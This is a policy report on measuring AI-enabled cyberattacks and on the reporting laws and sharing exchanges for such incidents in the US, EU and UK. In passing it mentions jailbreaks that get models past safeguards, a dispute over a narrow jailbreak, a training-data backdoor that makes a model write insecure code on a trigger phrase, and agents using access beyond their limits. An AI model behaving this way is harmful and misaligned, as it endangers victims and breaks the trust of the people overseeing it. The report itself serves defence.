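Analysts can reduce this problem by measuring things that attackers can't easily disguise or can't change without making their attacks less effective. For example, a thief who wants data quickly can hide the use of AI more easily than the speed of the theft. Slowing down to look ordinary would give up part of the advantage.

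### A catastrophe without a trend

Counting attacks cannot give timely warning of the rarest and worst ones. Suppose attacks that shut down a country's power grid happen once in ten years on average, and everyone notices them, so that *p* = 1. If AI doubled the rate, the rule λ*p* ≥ 9/*g*² would require a 90-year period, long enough to expect nine attacks at the old rate. An attack might also be the first of its kind, so there would be no baseline to compare it with.

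Catastrophic attacks are rare, so warning has to come from more frequent events that might precede one, such as intrusions into power companies that end before any damage, failed attempts, or a model's success on a test range with industrial equipment. With so few catastrophes to check against, it is uncertain how strongly these events predict one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. For an attack that would happen once in a decade, conclusive data would take generations to collect, so governments have to base their decisions on the precursors alone.

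## Reporting laws and legal protection for sharing

A government that wants more records of attacks can protect organisations that share them voluntarily or require organisations to report them. The United States has protected voluntary sharing since 2015 and is still finalising a broad reporting requirement. The European Union and the United Kingdom rely mainly on mandatory reporting.

### What the 2015 Act protects

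The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has the same initials as the agency CISA but is separate from it. The Act lets companies share "defensive measures" (tools and procedures that detect or stop a threat) and "cyber threat indicators", a much broader category than indicators of compromise. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of seven US departments and agencies, explains that cyber threat indicators include methods of exploiting vulnerabilities and of tricking users into defeating their own security. The statute's definition also covers the harm an incident caused and, unless another law forbids disclosure, "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". A company could therefore share most of a good case record under the Act, including the order of the attacker's steps and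 any evidence of AI use.

The Act's official text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, allows this sharing with other companies or the federal government for cybersecurity purposes, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company over sharing that follows the Act's rules. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1503*, a summary of one section of the Act, adds that companies can exchange indicators without violating antitrust law and that state open-records laws do not apply to what they voluntarily share. Before sharing, a company must remove personal details not directly tied to the threat.

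These protections cover the sharing of information but not liability for the breach itself. Patients can still sue a hospital for leaving a server unpatched, so its lawyers have reason to discourage a written report.

The Act is also an imperfect fit for AI developers. A network address used by a banned account plausibly counts as an indicator, but an agreement between developers to refuse the same customers goes beyond exchanging information. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share intelligence. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but that Congress should update them for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone queries a model heavily to train a copy of it.

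### Lapses and short extensions

The Act expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. Congress has since revived it through temporary spending laws, first until 30 January 2026 and then until the end of September. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Sources disagree about how often the Act has lapsed. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*, writes of "a handful". On 8 December, the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again.

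Anyone who shares information during a lapse in the Act takes a legal risk, though information that companies shared before the lapse stays protected. Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing since the original expiry, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His impression suggests that established groups depend less on the Act than newcomers do, though he is one person and leads a group whose members already share.

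A long renewal has support in both parties. Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, has held it up because he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has sponsored two bills to extend the Act through fiscal 2035, one of which would also have protected companies that shared information during the 2025 lapse. A House committee unanimously approved its own extension to 2035, but the full House had not voted on it by October.

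Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that three dozen business groups had asked Congress to renew the law for another ten years, to the same date. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that they proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections improves the prospects for renewal. Matishak expects it to put Maggie Hassan, a co-sponsor of one of Peters's bills, in charge of the committee from January.

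### The automated exchange

In 2016 CISA opened Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that lets government bodies and companies exchange cyber threat indicators automatically in real time. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the DHS Office of Inspector General, which oversees CISA, gives the volume of sharing and the number of participants.

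| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The volume fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency that had supplied about nine million entries left the exchange. The Record reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns. The number of participants had already halved in 2021, when the volume fell by only 18%, so the loss of members was a separate problem. The inspector general blamed that loss partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping members.

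The recovery in 2024 also came from a single participant. A cybersecurity platform that joined in March supplied 89% of the entries in the exchange's public collection and 83% in its federal collection. If the two collections made up nearly the whole total, the other participants together supplied only about 1.5 million entries.

Most participants stopped sharing while the 2015 Act still protected them, so the loss of legal protection can't explain the fall. The quality of the data may have contributed, since DHS OIG (2022) had found limited progress in improving it. For the 2025 report, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views. The ten who replied found the exchange useful, but people who had stopped using it had little reason to answer.

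With swings this large from single suppliers, the volume is no guide to the number of attacks.

### A US duty to report

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), signed in March 2022, will require many organisations to report serious incidents and ransom payments to CISA once the agency's final rule takes effect. They will have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

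CISA published a draft rule in April 2024. The law required a final rule within 18 months, but CISA missed that deadline in October 2025 and later targets in May and September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the rule was still listed as pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

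*US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) cites an industry estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply with the draft US cyber reporting rules. The draft covers organisations above a certain size in 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, and some smaller organisations, including certain hospitals. CISA could subpoena those that didn't report.

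The statute requires reports to include much of what a useful record contains, such as the dates of the incident, the vulnerabilities and techniques the attackers used, and the effect on operations. Organisations must also update their reports as they learn more. The draft rule would make them keep logs and other evidence for two years. That would help investigators who return to a case, but an organisation may have deleted some logs before it noticed the intruder.

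CIRCIA also addresses one cause of the unwritten reports described earlier. The public can't obtain a submitted report under freedom of information law, and plaintiffs can't demand it in a lawsuit, so a victim's lawyer has less reason to object to it. But the protection doesn't cover the underlying facts or documents written for other purposes, so the lawyer may still keep the investigation's findings out of writing and put as little as possible in the report to CISA.

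### CISA's new form

On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed incident reporting form. It records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (deceiving people into helping the attacker), hacking techniques or an insider, and describes the attacker's activity using terms from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. CISA expects the better data to help it connect incidents that would otherwise look separate. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report, and CISA has not announced whether organisations will use this form under CIRCIA.

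Mascellino's account of the changes mentions no question about the attacker's use of AI. A victim could still report some AI use through ATT&CK's new entries for AI-enabled techniques. But if a report doesn't mention AI, an analyst can't tell whether the victim found no sign of it, never looked, or thought it irrelevant. A separate question about AI would need an answer option such as "not investigated" and a field for evidence. Otherwise, victims' guesses would add false labels that can hide a real trend.

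### Duties in the EU and the UK

The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in 18 sectors to report significant incidents to their national authority or incident-response team. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and, usually, a final report a month later. The notification includes indicators of compromise if the organisation has them, and the final report gives the likely cause. EU countries had until October 2024 to put NIS2 into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of them that they had not fully done so.

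Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting a product's security. The first report is due within 24 hours and goes to both a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Unlike CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, these reports don't depend on an agency finding the evidence itself. They could also improve measurements of time to exploit, if manufacturers record the date of the first known attack as well as the date they learned of it.

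Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act places a duty on AI developers as such. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. "Serious" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An espionage campaign that only stole business secrets might not count as serious.

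A voluntary code of practice goes further and commits developers who sign it to report serious cybersecurity breaches related to their models within five days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, but Meta refused. The code mentions cyberattacks, but it is debatable whether "related to" a model includes every attack that used one. The Act also has separate incident rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run power grids. Those rules matter less here because a general chatbot that helps someone write malware is not normally a high-risk system. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the requirements for high-risk systems.

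In the UK, regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services to report incidents to their sector's regulator within 72 hours. They cover only incidents with a significant effect on the service, so an intruder who copies a power company's data without disrupting supply may never appear in the reports. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would widen the definition to include incidents that could have such an effect. It would also cover data centres and firms that manage other companies' IT, and require a first notification within 24 hours, with a copy to the NCSC. Much of this depends on further regulations.

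| Law | What organisations report | Who receives it | What others can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US), not yet in effect | Serious incidents; ransom payments | CISA, which shares with other federal agencies | Anonymised public summaries every quarter |
| NIS2 (EU) | Significant incidents | National authority or response team | Summaries for ENISA every three months; warnings to other affected EU countries |
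| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Exploited flaws; severe product incidents | National response team and ENISA | A trend report for governments every two years |
| AI Act (EU), general-purpose models | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular public dataset |
| UK regulations of 2018 | Incidents that disrupt essential services | Sector regulator | No regular public dataset |

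None of these laws gives researchers a general right to read individual reports. CIRCIA comes closest, because it requires CISA to look for ways to support academic research with incident data while respecting the law's protections. Governments outside the EU have no automatic access to NIS2 reports, although a campaign against European hospitals might well spread to British or American ones.

### Objections to sharing and reporting

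Companies complain most about having to report the same incident several times. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes a panel convened by the US Government Accountability Office. The panel heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. About 72,000 defence contractors covered by CIRCIA already report to the Department of Defense.

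Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, replied that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CIRCIA also lets an organisation report only once if another agency requires substantially similar information on a similar timeline and has an agreement to share it with CISA. How much this helps depends on how many agencies sign such agreements. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several EU reporting duties. Fewer duplicate reports would also help analysts, who might otherwise count the same incident twice under different names.

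Many companies also consider the draft CIRCIA rule too broad. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency to Hold Town Halls On Data Breach Reporting Changes* (2026) reports that CISA sought more advice on the rule's scope and burden. Under a narrower rule, reports from fewer organisations can still show a trend if the same kinds of organisation report the same kinds of incident each year.

With a 72-hour deadline, the first report will also often be wrong or nearly empty. At the US agency that attackers entered in July 2024, staff responded on 31 July, so a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 3 August, probably before a thorough investigation was complete. This is an acceptable tradeoff for warning other potential victims quickly. Analysts should use the later updates to measure trends, and CISA would have to insist on receiving them.

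Privacy was a major worry about the 2015 Act, but the inspectors general found no known harm to Americans' privacy from sharing under it in 2023 and 2024, and no notices that anyone had failed to remove personal details. These findings are reassuring, although people whose details reached an agency might never find out. Like the MISP findings, they are also weaker evidence about full case records.

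Paul objects on free speech grounds, and his amendment would make it illegal for the FBI to threaten social media companies to restrict what people post. Peters has replied that Paul is confusing the Act with the agency CISA, whose contacts with these companies about posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election angered Paul. The text of the Act supports Peters, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions protected by the First Amendment. But Paul's amendment could still restrain officials who pressure companies without relying on the Act, so the underlying disagreement is over whether a cybersecurity law should wait for a separate rule on government pressure to restrict speech.

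### Notifications or trend data?

CIRCIA has the best chance of producing trend data. If only one in a hundred of the 316,000 organisations reported an incident each year, CISA would receive about 260 reports a month. That is enough to reveal a 20% rise by the rule of thumb for unconnected attacks, although campaigns with many victims would make the count less reliable. The reports would also come from a fairly stable group of organisations and contain dates and techniques.

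The first results would be hard to interpret because reports would probably increase as organisations learned about the duty to report, even if attacks did not. If the rule took effect in mid-2027, analysts could not compare two full years of reports until mid-2029. Monthly counts could give a useful warning sooner, once CISA had perhaps a year of data to compare them with, but open-weight models have recently taken less time than that to catch up with the best closed ones.

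NIS2 already produces regular summaries, but they combine reports from countries with different reporting thresholds and levels of compliance. Quarterly totals also leave out the order and timing of the attackers' steps. ENISA can issue guidance to make the summaries more comparable, and could ask each country to include a few standard measures, such as the median time from entry to data theft. The first trend report under the Cyber Resilience Act is not due until September 2028, but ENISA will receive the underlying notifications within days of each discovery and could count them much sooner.

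The mandatory reports will also say little about failed attacks. NIS2 lets organisations report near misses voluntarily, but most will have little reason to.

Evidence of AI use can also be split between governments. If an attacker used an AI model to disrupt an American power company, the victim would report the attack to CISA under CIRCIA, and the model's developer might have to report it to the European Union's AI Office under the AI Act. Neither law requires the two reports to share a case number.

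## Proposals for confidential exchange between AI developers, defenders and governments

Reporting laws require victims to inform an authority, usually only after serious harm. Members of a confidential exchange also get information back, and they can share things that no law makes them report, such as a failed attack or a new way around a model's safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), voluntary channels suit such early signs better than formal reports do, but companies will hold back if joining an exchange exposes them to new reporting duties.

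Six American AI developers already run an exchange of this kind, and the US government has set up another for software flaws. The other exchanges described here are still plans or proposals.

### The developers' own agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI companies support to work on safety and security. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information with one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the information has to fit one of three categories:

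- Vulnerabilities in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats to AI models, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons.

Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving threat detection, designing tests, and training models to close known gaps. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. Concerns about both are among the reasons rivals don't share information.

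By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, according to its *Progress Update*. The Forum reports that these exchanges led to concrete improvements at member companies. It has not published how many items they exchanged, how quickly, or which companies contributed. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it.

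The definition of a threat is narrow. Threats to frontier AI clearly include trying to steal a model, but may not include using one to break into a hospital. Members could still discuss the hospital attack if the attacker had used a jailbreak or revealed a dangerous capability. The Forum may be more flexible in practice, since it has briefed members on lessons from OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which describe this kind of misuse.

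None of the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models is a member of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore sharing with governments. But a developer that can't see how people use its model has little misuse data to contribute.

### An ISAC for AI

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security, the National Cyber Director's office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to create an ISAC, or threat-sharing centre, for AI. Existing ISACs each serve a sector, such as banking, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that this would be the first to serve a technology. AI companies would probably exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses to dangers such as autonomous malware.

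In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo on how to set up the centre was circulating among the agencies concerned. He mentioned several options but gave no completion date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quoted him as describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". The government does not appear to have announced an opening since then, so the centre's members, the speed of its warnings and its legal protections are all undecided. The 2015 Act would cover some of the sharing for as long as Congress keeps it in force.

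Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to build a separate group later. The delay may be leading companies to do so anyway. They proposed their own exchange six months after Andersen spoke.

Supporters also want different things from the centre. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends a two-way exchange between developers and national security agencies, mainly to protect models from tampering. For example, an attacker might plant text in a model's training data so that the model later writes insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. A centre could do valuable work stopping such attacks without collecting anything about criminals who use AI against hospitals.

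### A centre for classified intelligence

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a more secretive body, an AI Threat Fusion Center where AI developers and intelligence agencies would combine what they know. Developers would send patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, findings about what their models can do, and evidence of foreign misuse. They would leave out proprietary information and logs that identify users. The agencies would contribute classified intelligence about who is seeking dangerous capabilities.

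Sharing would happen daily, but few people could read everything. The US government is slow to give company staff security clearance, and only US citizens would qualify. Hersman therefore suggests a small core group with clearance, one-time briefings for others, and less secret versions of reports for wider use. The centre would also lower the classification of material as it aged.

Companies that took part would get legal protection for sharing in good faith, and the government could not use their information to punish them. The centre would stay separate from domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection. Companies and the government would govern it jointly. Hersman models the centre on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from several agencies under written rules for protecting information about Americans.

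The law is a bigger obstacle here than in ordinary cybersecurity. If a developer found that its model could help design a weapon, sharing that finding might break export control law and expose the company to criminal liability, so keeping quiet would be safer. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change these rules.

The centre would prioritise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, starting with biological risks. Hersman thinks sharing about cyberattacks is better developed, at least for unclassified information. That is true of indicators of compromise but not of case records that show an attacker's timing and use of AI, so the centre might not fill the main gap in cyber data for some time.

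Hersman hoped to use a 120-day deadline in a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, which told agencies to build partnerships for sharing threat intelligence. If the period ran from the memorandum's date, it ended in early October. The centre remains a proposal. According to Hersman, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has similarly proposed that the government designate a "federal fusion point for AI risk information". An existing office could take on this role, which would be quicker than setting up a new body with its own secure computers and buildings.

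Some sharing does not need a new body. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that US security agencies can already exchange cyber threat intelligence with AI companies, although sharing some of what the agencies know would reveal secret sources or methods.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an Nvidia-led group of more than 120 technology organisations, announced plans for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft under which organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. Participants would analyse each case together, from the model and its tools to the people supervising it, and would promptly notify any other organisation affected. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and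 guidance for everyone.

The draft applies to both open and proprietary AI systems, and its governance rules would stop any single vendor from controlling the findings. The exchange would comply with existing legal duties, but the draft does not create new legal protection for those who report. The backers invited outside proposals on how the exchange should work, so many details were still undecided in August.

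SAFE would mostly deal with AI systems that misbehave or fail. A typical case might be a company's own AI agent using access it should not have had. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tested a boundary and failed to cross it. Ordinary systems for reporting software flaws don't handle such cases well, since there may be no patch to issue.

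These near misses differ from the failed attacks that would help measure attackers' capability, because a company's agent might act outside its limits without any attacker involved. SAFE would help with early warning mainly if its reports also recorded cases where someone deliberately used an agent in an attack.

### What the White House has set up

The main US measure is an executive order of June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It gives the Treasury the lead on a clearinghouse that will work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to scan software for flaws, check the findings and decide which patches should go out first, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The order also provides for a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to share models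 with the government before release.

In July the administration set up a coordination group under the order. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that AI developers and providers of essential services would use the group to share vulnerabilities that AI had found and avoid duplicating work. Some developers of open models are taking part, but Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, did not name them. The group could help get flaws fixed sooner, but a list of flaws, like the CVE list, does not show what attackers are doing.

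*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Audits might reveal how well a developer detects misuse, but none of these commitments in itself requires developers to share records of attacks. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding.

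In early October, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. On 12 November, its members discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters. They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Together, these steps could produce records from both AI developers and the operators attacked, but the members adopted no rules or new legal protections.

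CISA, which runs the existing exchanges and will receive reports under CIRCIA, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). McKay reported in November that the agency had lost about a third of its staff under Trump (*Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?*, 2026). An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

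CISA does have a role in the classified tests, for which the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, lists it as jointly responsible with the Treasury and the National Security Agency. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, insisted that the agency was ready to play a leading role under the June order, Cybersecurity Dive reported. But the same article noted that many of the agency's experts in areas such as AI security had left. The Treasury may not be able to make up for this lost expertise quickly, because it is relatively new to AI and has published little about which of its offices will do the work.

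ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* reports that the government's June order expands hiring for cybersecurity and that the national security memorandum creates a reserve of outside AI experts for emergencies. A reserve could help in a crisis, but collecting comparable records every month for years requires permanent staff.

### The dispute over Mythos and Fable

Hersman uses a dispute from June 2026 to show what can happen without a shared set of facts. Anthropic first offered its Mythos models only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. On 12 June, in Hersman's account, the US government forced the company to withdraw Mythos and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

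Anthropic disputed the decision and said it was triggered by a narrow, non-universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocked some forbidden requests but not all. Less is public about the government's side. Reuters reported on 30 June, citing a source, that the United States would lift export controls on Fable, which suggests officials had used those controls to force the withdrawal. Hersman quotes no official explanation of why the jailbreak was serious enough to justify the withdrawal.

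Anthropic's description is not enough to determine whether the government was right. A jailbreak that only unlocked help with writing exploits would be narrow, but it might be all an attacker needed. To judge the danger, both sides would need to know which requests the jailbreak unlocked, how often it worked, whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and whether anyone had already used it. A developer can answer some of these questions from its own tests and logs, while intelligence agencies may have better evidence about attackers. Hersman writes that government and industry had no routine way to combine such evidence, so they made up the rules as they went along.

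Shared facts might have shortened the dispute without preventing it, because two sides can agree on how often a jailbreak works and still disagree about how much risk to accept. Hersman also thinks the episode damaged trust, because the government's action seemed punitive and arbitrary. Less trust makes a shared channel harder to build.

Experts disagreed even on whether Mythos was a sudden advance. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee on 4 June that recent models were in line with long-term trends. Meserole cited a forecast from early 2025 that the best score on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. Leading models scored about 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos.

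AISI, by contrast, had found Mythos Preview far above the earlier trend on hacking tasks. The two findings concern different skills, but the choice of measure also matters. A score capped at 100% has little room to rise near the top. The rise from 80% to 93% looks modest, but it means the model failed only about a third as often. Officials who had seen only one of these measurements would have judged the urgency differently.

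### Protecting AI companies or detecting attackers

AI creates risks both to AI systems and to ordinary systems that attackers target with AI. In April, Kertai and Castro (2026) argued in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* that the US government had concentrated on protecting AI systems. They wanted shared channels that would give agencies early insight into new AI-enabled attack techniques. The table shows how far the main arrangements would provide this insight.

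| Arrangement | Who contributes | What they send | Who can read it | How fast | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI developers | Flaws in models, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Members | Ongoing; no public deadline | Limits on use; safeguards for trade secrets and antitrust | Operating since March 2025 |
| AI ISAC | Probably AI developers and agencies | Threats involving AI | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Planned |
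| AI Threat Fusion Center | AI developers and intelligence agencies | Signs of misuse, capability findings, classified intelligence | Cleared staff; edited versions for some others | Daily | No punitive use; legal safe harbour | Proposed |
| SAFE | Organisations that build or use AI | AI security incidents and near misses | Undecided; some guidance public | Prompt notice to those affected | Confidential reporting | Draft in August 2026 |
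| White House coordination group | AI developers and essential services | Software flaws that AI has found | Members | Not public | Not public | Set up in July 2026 |

Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken model to write an exploit, breaks into a hospital and steals its data in an hour. Under the Forum's agreement, the model's developer could warn five other companies about the jailbreak. The coordination group could circulate the flaw if a member had found it. Hersman's centre might receive the prompts. SAFE would have a clear role only if one of the hospital's own AI systems had failed. But nobody would necessarily connect the developer's record of the misuse with the hospital's record of the attack, and without that connection nobody could tell how much time the model had saved.

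The Forum could get closer to a trend measure without waiting for a new institution. Each member could report how many accounts it banned for cyber misuse each month, under a shared definition. If members also shared the accounts' email addresses and payment details as codes that match across companies, the Forum could count the users who appeared on more than one list and estimate how many the companies had missed. For example, if one developer banned 800 such users and another banned 500, with 40 on both lists, the capture-recapture method used for fish and ransomware would give an estimated total of 10,000.

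That estimate could be far too high because many attackers use only one model, or far too low because others move to a second developer after the first bans them. Resold accounts would also hide some matches. The change from year to year might still be informative if these habits stayed similar, though it isn't clear that the agreement's permitted uses allow members to publish such a figure.

Analysts would also need to compare developers' counts with what happens to victims. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that the government and companies jointly design a system to track breaches and identify similar attacks. If that system and the developers used the same case number for each attack, analysts could compare the attacks in which AI use was certain with the rest.

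### How experts ranked information sharing

People who work on AI security generally want more exchange. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues published a ranking of possible projects, based on structured interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, followed by a workshop. Participants judged the projects separately on importance and on cost-effectiveness, meaning the security gained for the effort and money spent.

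Information and incident sharing ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. It ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, behind projects that sound cheaper, such as a public collection of security tools and playbooks for responding to incidents. The lower rank is plausible because an exchange needs staff, secure systems and lawyers for as long as it runs.

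Several of the researchers had a financial interest in some of the results. Staff of Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, helped design the interviews and workshop, and standards for such testing ranked second in cost-effectiveness. The researchers disclosed this conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The disclosure does not list information sharing among the recommendations that are good for Irregular's business, so the conflict is less of a concern for information sharing's ranking.

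The ranking is harder to use for choosing between the proposals, because it treats sharing among developers, industry and government as one project that covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. A participant who wanted better protection for AI models could have given that project the same high score as a participant who wanted to count attacks on hospitals.

### Government leverage, company control and small defenders

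A developer that tells the government about a weakness in its model may give officials a reason to take the model off the market. Hersman does not say how the government learned of the jailbreak in June, so the case is not evidence that sharing leads to punishment, but developers may well read it that way. A rule against using such reports to punish developers would help, but it could not reasonably stop the government from acting on an urgent danger, because warnings are of little use if nobody may act on them. A workable compromise might let officials use a report to warn victims and require a repair, but not to fine the company that volunteered it.

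Leaving the exchange to companies creates the opposite problem, because the Forum's members fund it, choose what to share and report on its success themselves. Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than starting new institutions, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law, export controls and the public release of information that companies give to agencies. The advice about speed is sensible, but it also favours the Forum. Independent reviewers with access to a sample of the shared records could check whether members contribute their most embarrassing cases or only the harmless ones. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that technical expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies, so these reviewers would need their own technical staff.

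Small defenders have the least influence over these plans, even though they may have the most to lose. Meserole expects AI to make poorly protected water, energy, health and local government systems more attractive targets, because attackers can automate work that previously wasn't worth their time. Few of the organisations that run these systems could spare someone to obtain a security clearance. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, and that they have had to take on more of their own defence after changes in federal support for the Multi-State ISAC, which serves them.

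The June order directs agencies to make security tools and, where appropriate, the strongest models available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Center for Internet Security's pilot will let state and local governments use OpenAI's technology to find flaws and decide which to fix first. But better tools don't give these organisations a place in the exchanges, and leaving them out would bias the data. If attackers first used AI against small towns, an exchange made up of AI developers, large banks and intelligence agencies could miss the rise in attacks. The Multi-State ISAC could reduce this bias by submitting anonymised case records on behalf of its members, if it had funding for staff to prepare them.

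## Proposals for public statistics and investigations

The exchanges described so far would mainly inform their own members. Others who want to know whether attackers are improving faster than before need published accounts of individual attacks or published statistics. A Paris-based network plans a yearly index, two researchers want a US board to investigate individual attacks, and US officials and lawmakers have twice tried to create government statistics.

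### INTAiC's yearly index

INTAiC, the Paris Peace Forum's network for studying how attackers misuse AI, plans to publish an AI-Cyber Threat Index and update it every year. The index is meant to assess how well the misuse works, how much capability it adds and what harm it does. No single observer sees a whole attack, so the Forum's white paper proposes combining five kinds of input.

| Input | Examples | Difficulty in measuring a trend |
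|---|---|---|
| Developers' telemetry | Attempts to get round a model's safeguards; automated abuse of model access | Stricter safeguards can lead to more attempts |
| Signs in attacks | Behaviour of malware that AI has altered; speed and success of automated phishing | Somebody has to recognise the AI |
| Vulnerability forecasts | Daily changes in EPSS scores; time from patch to exploit | Scores also move when FIRST revises its model |
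| Criminal markets | Prices of hacking tools and stolen access; sales of malicious models | Prices also depend on demand and policing |
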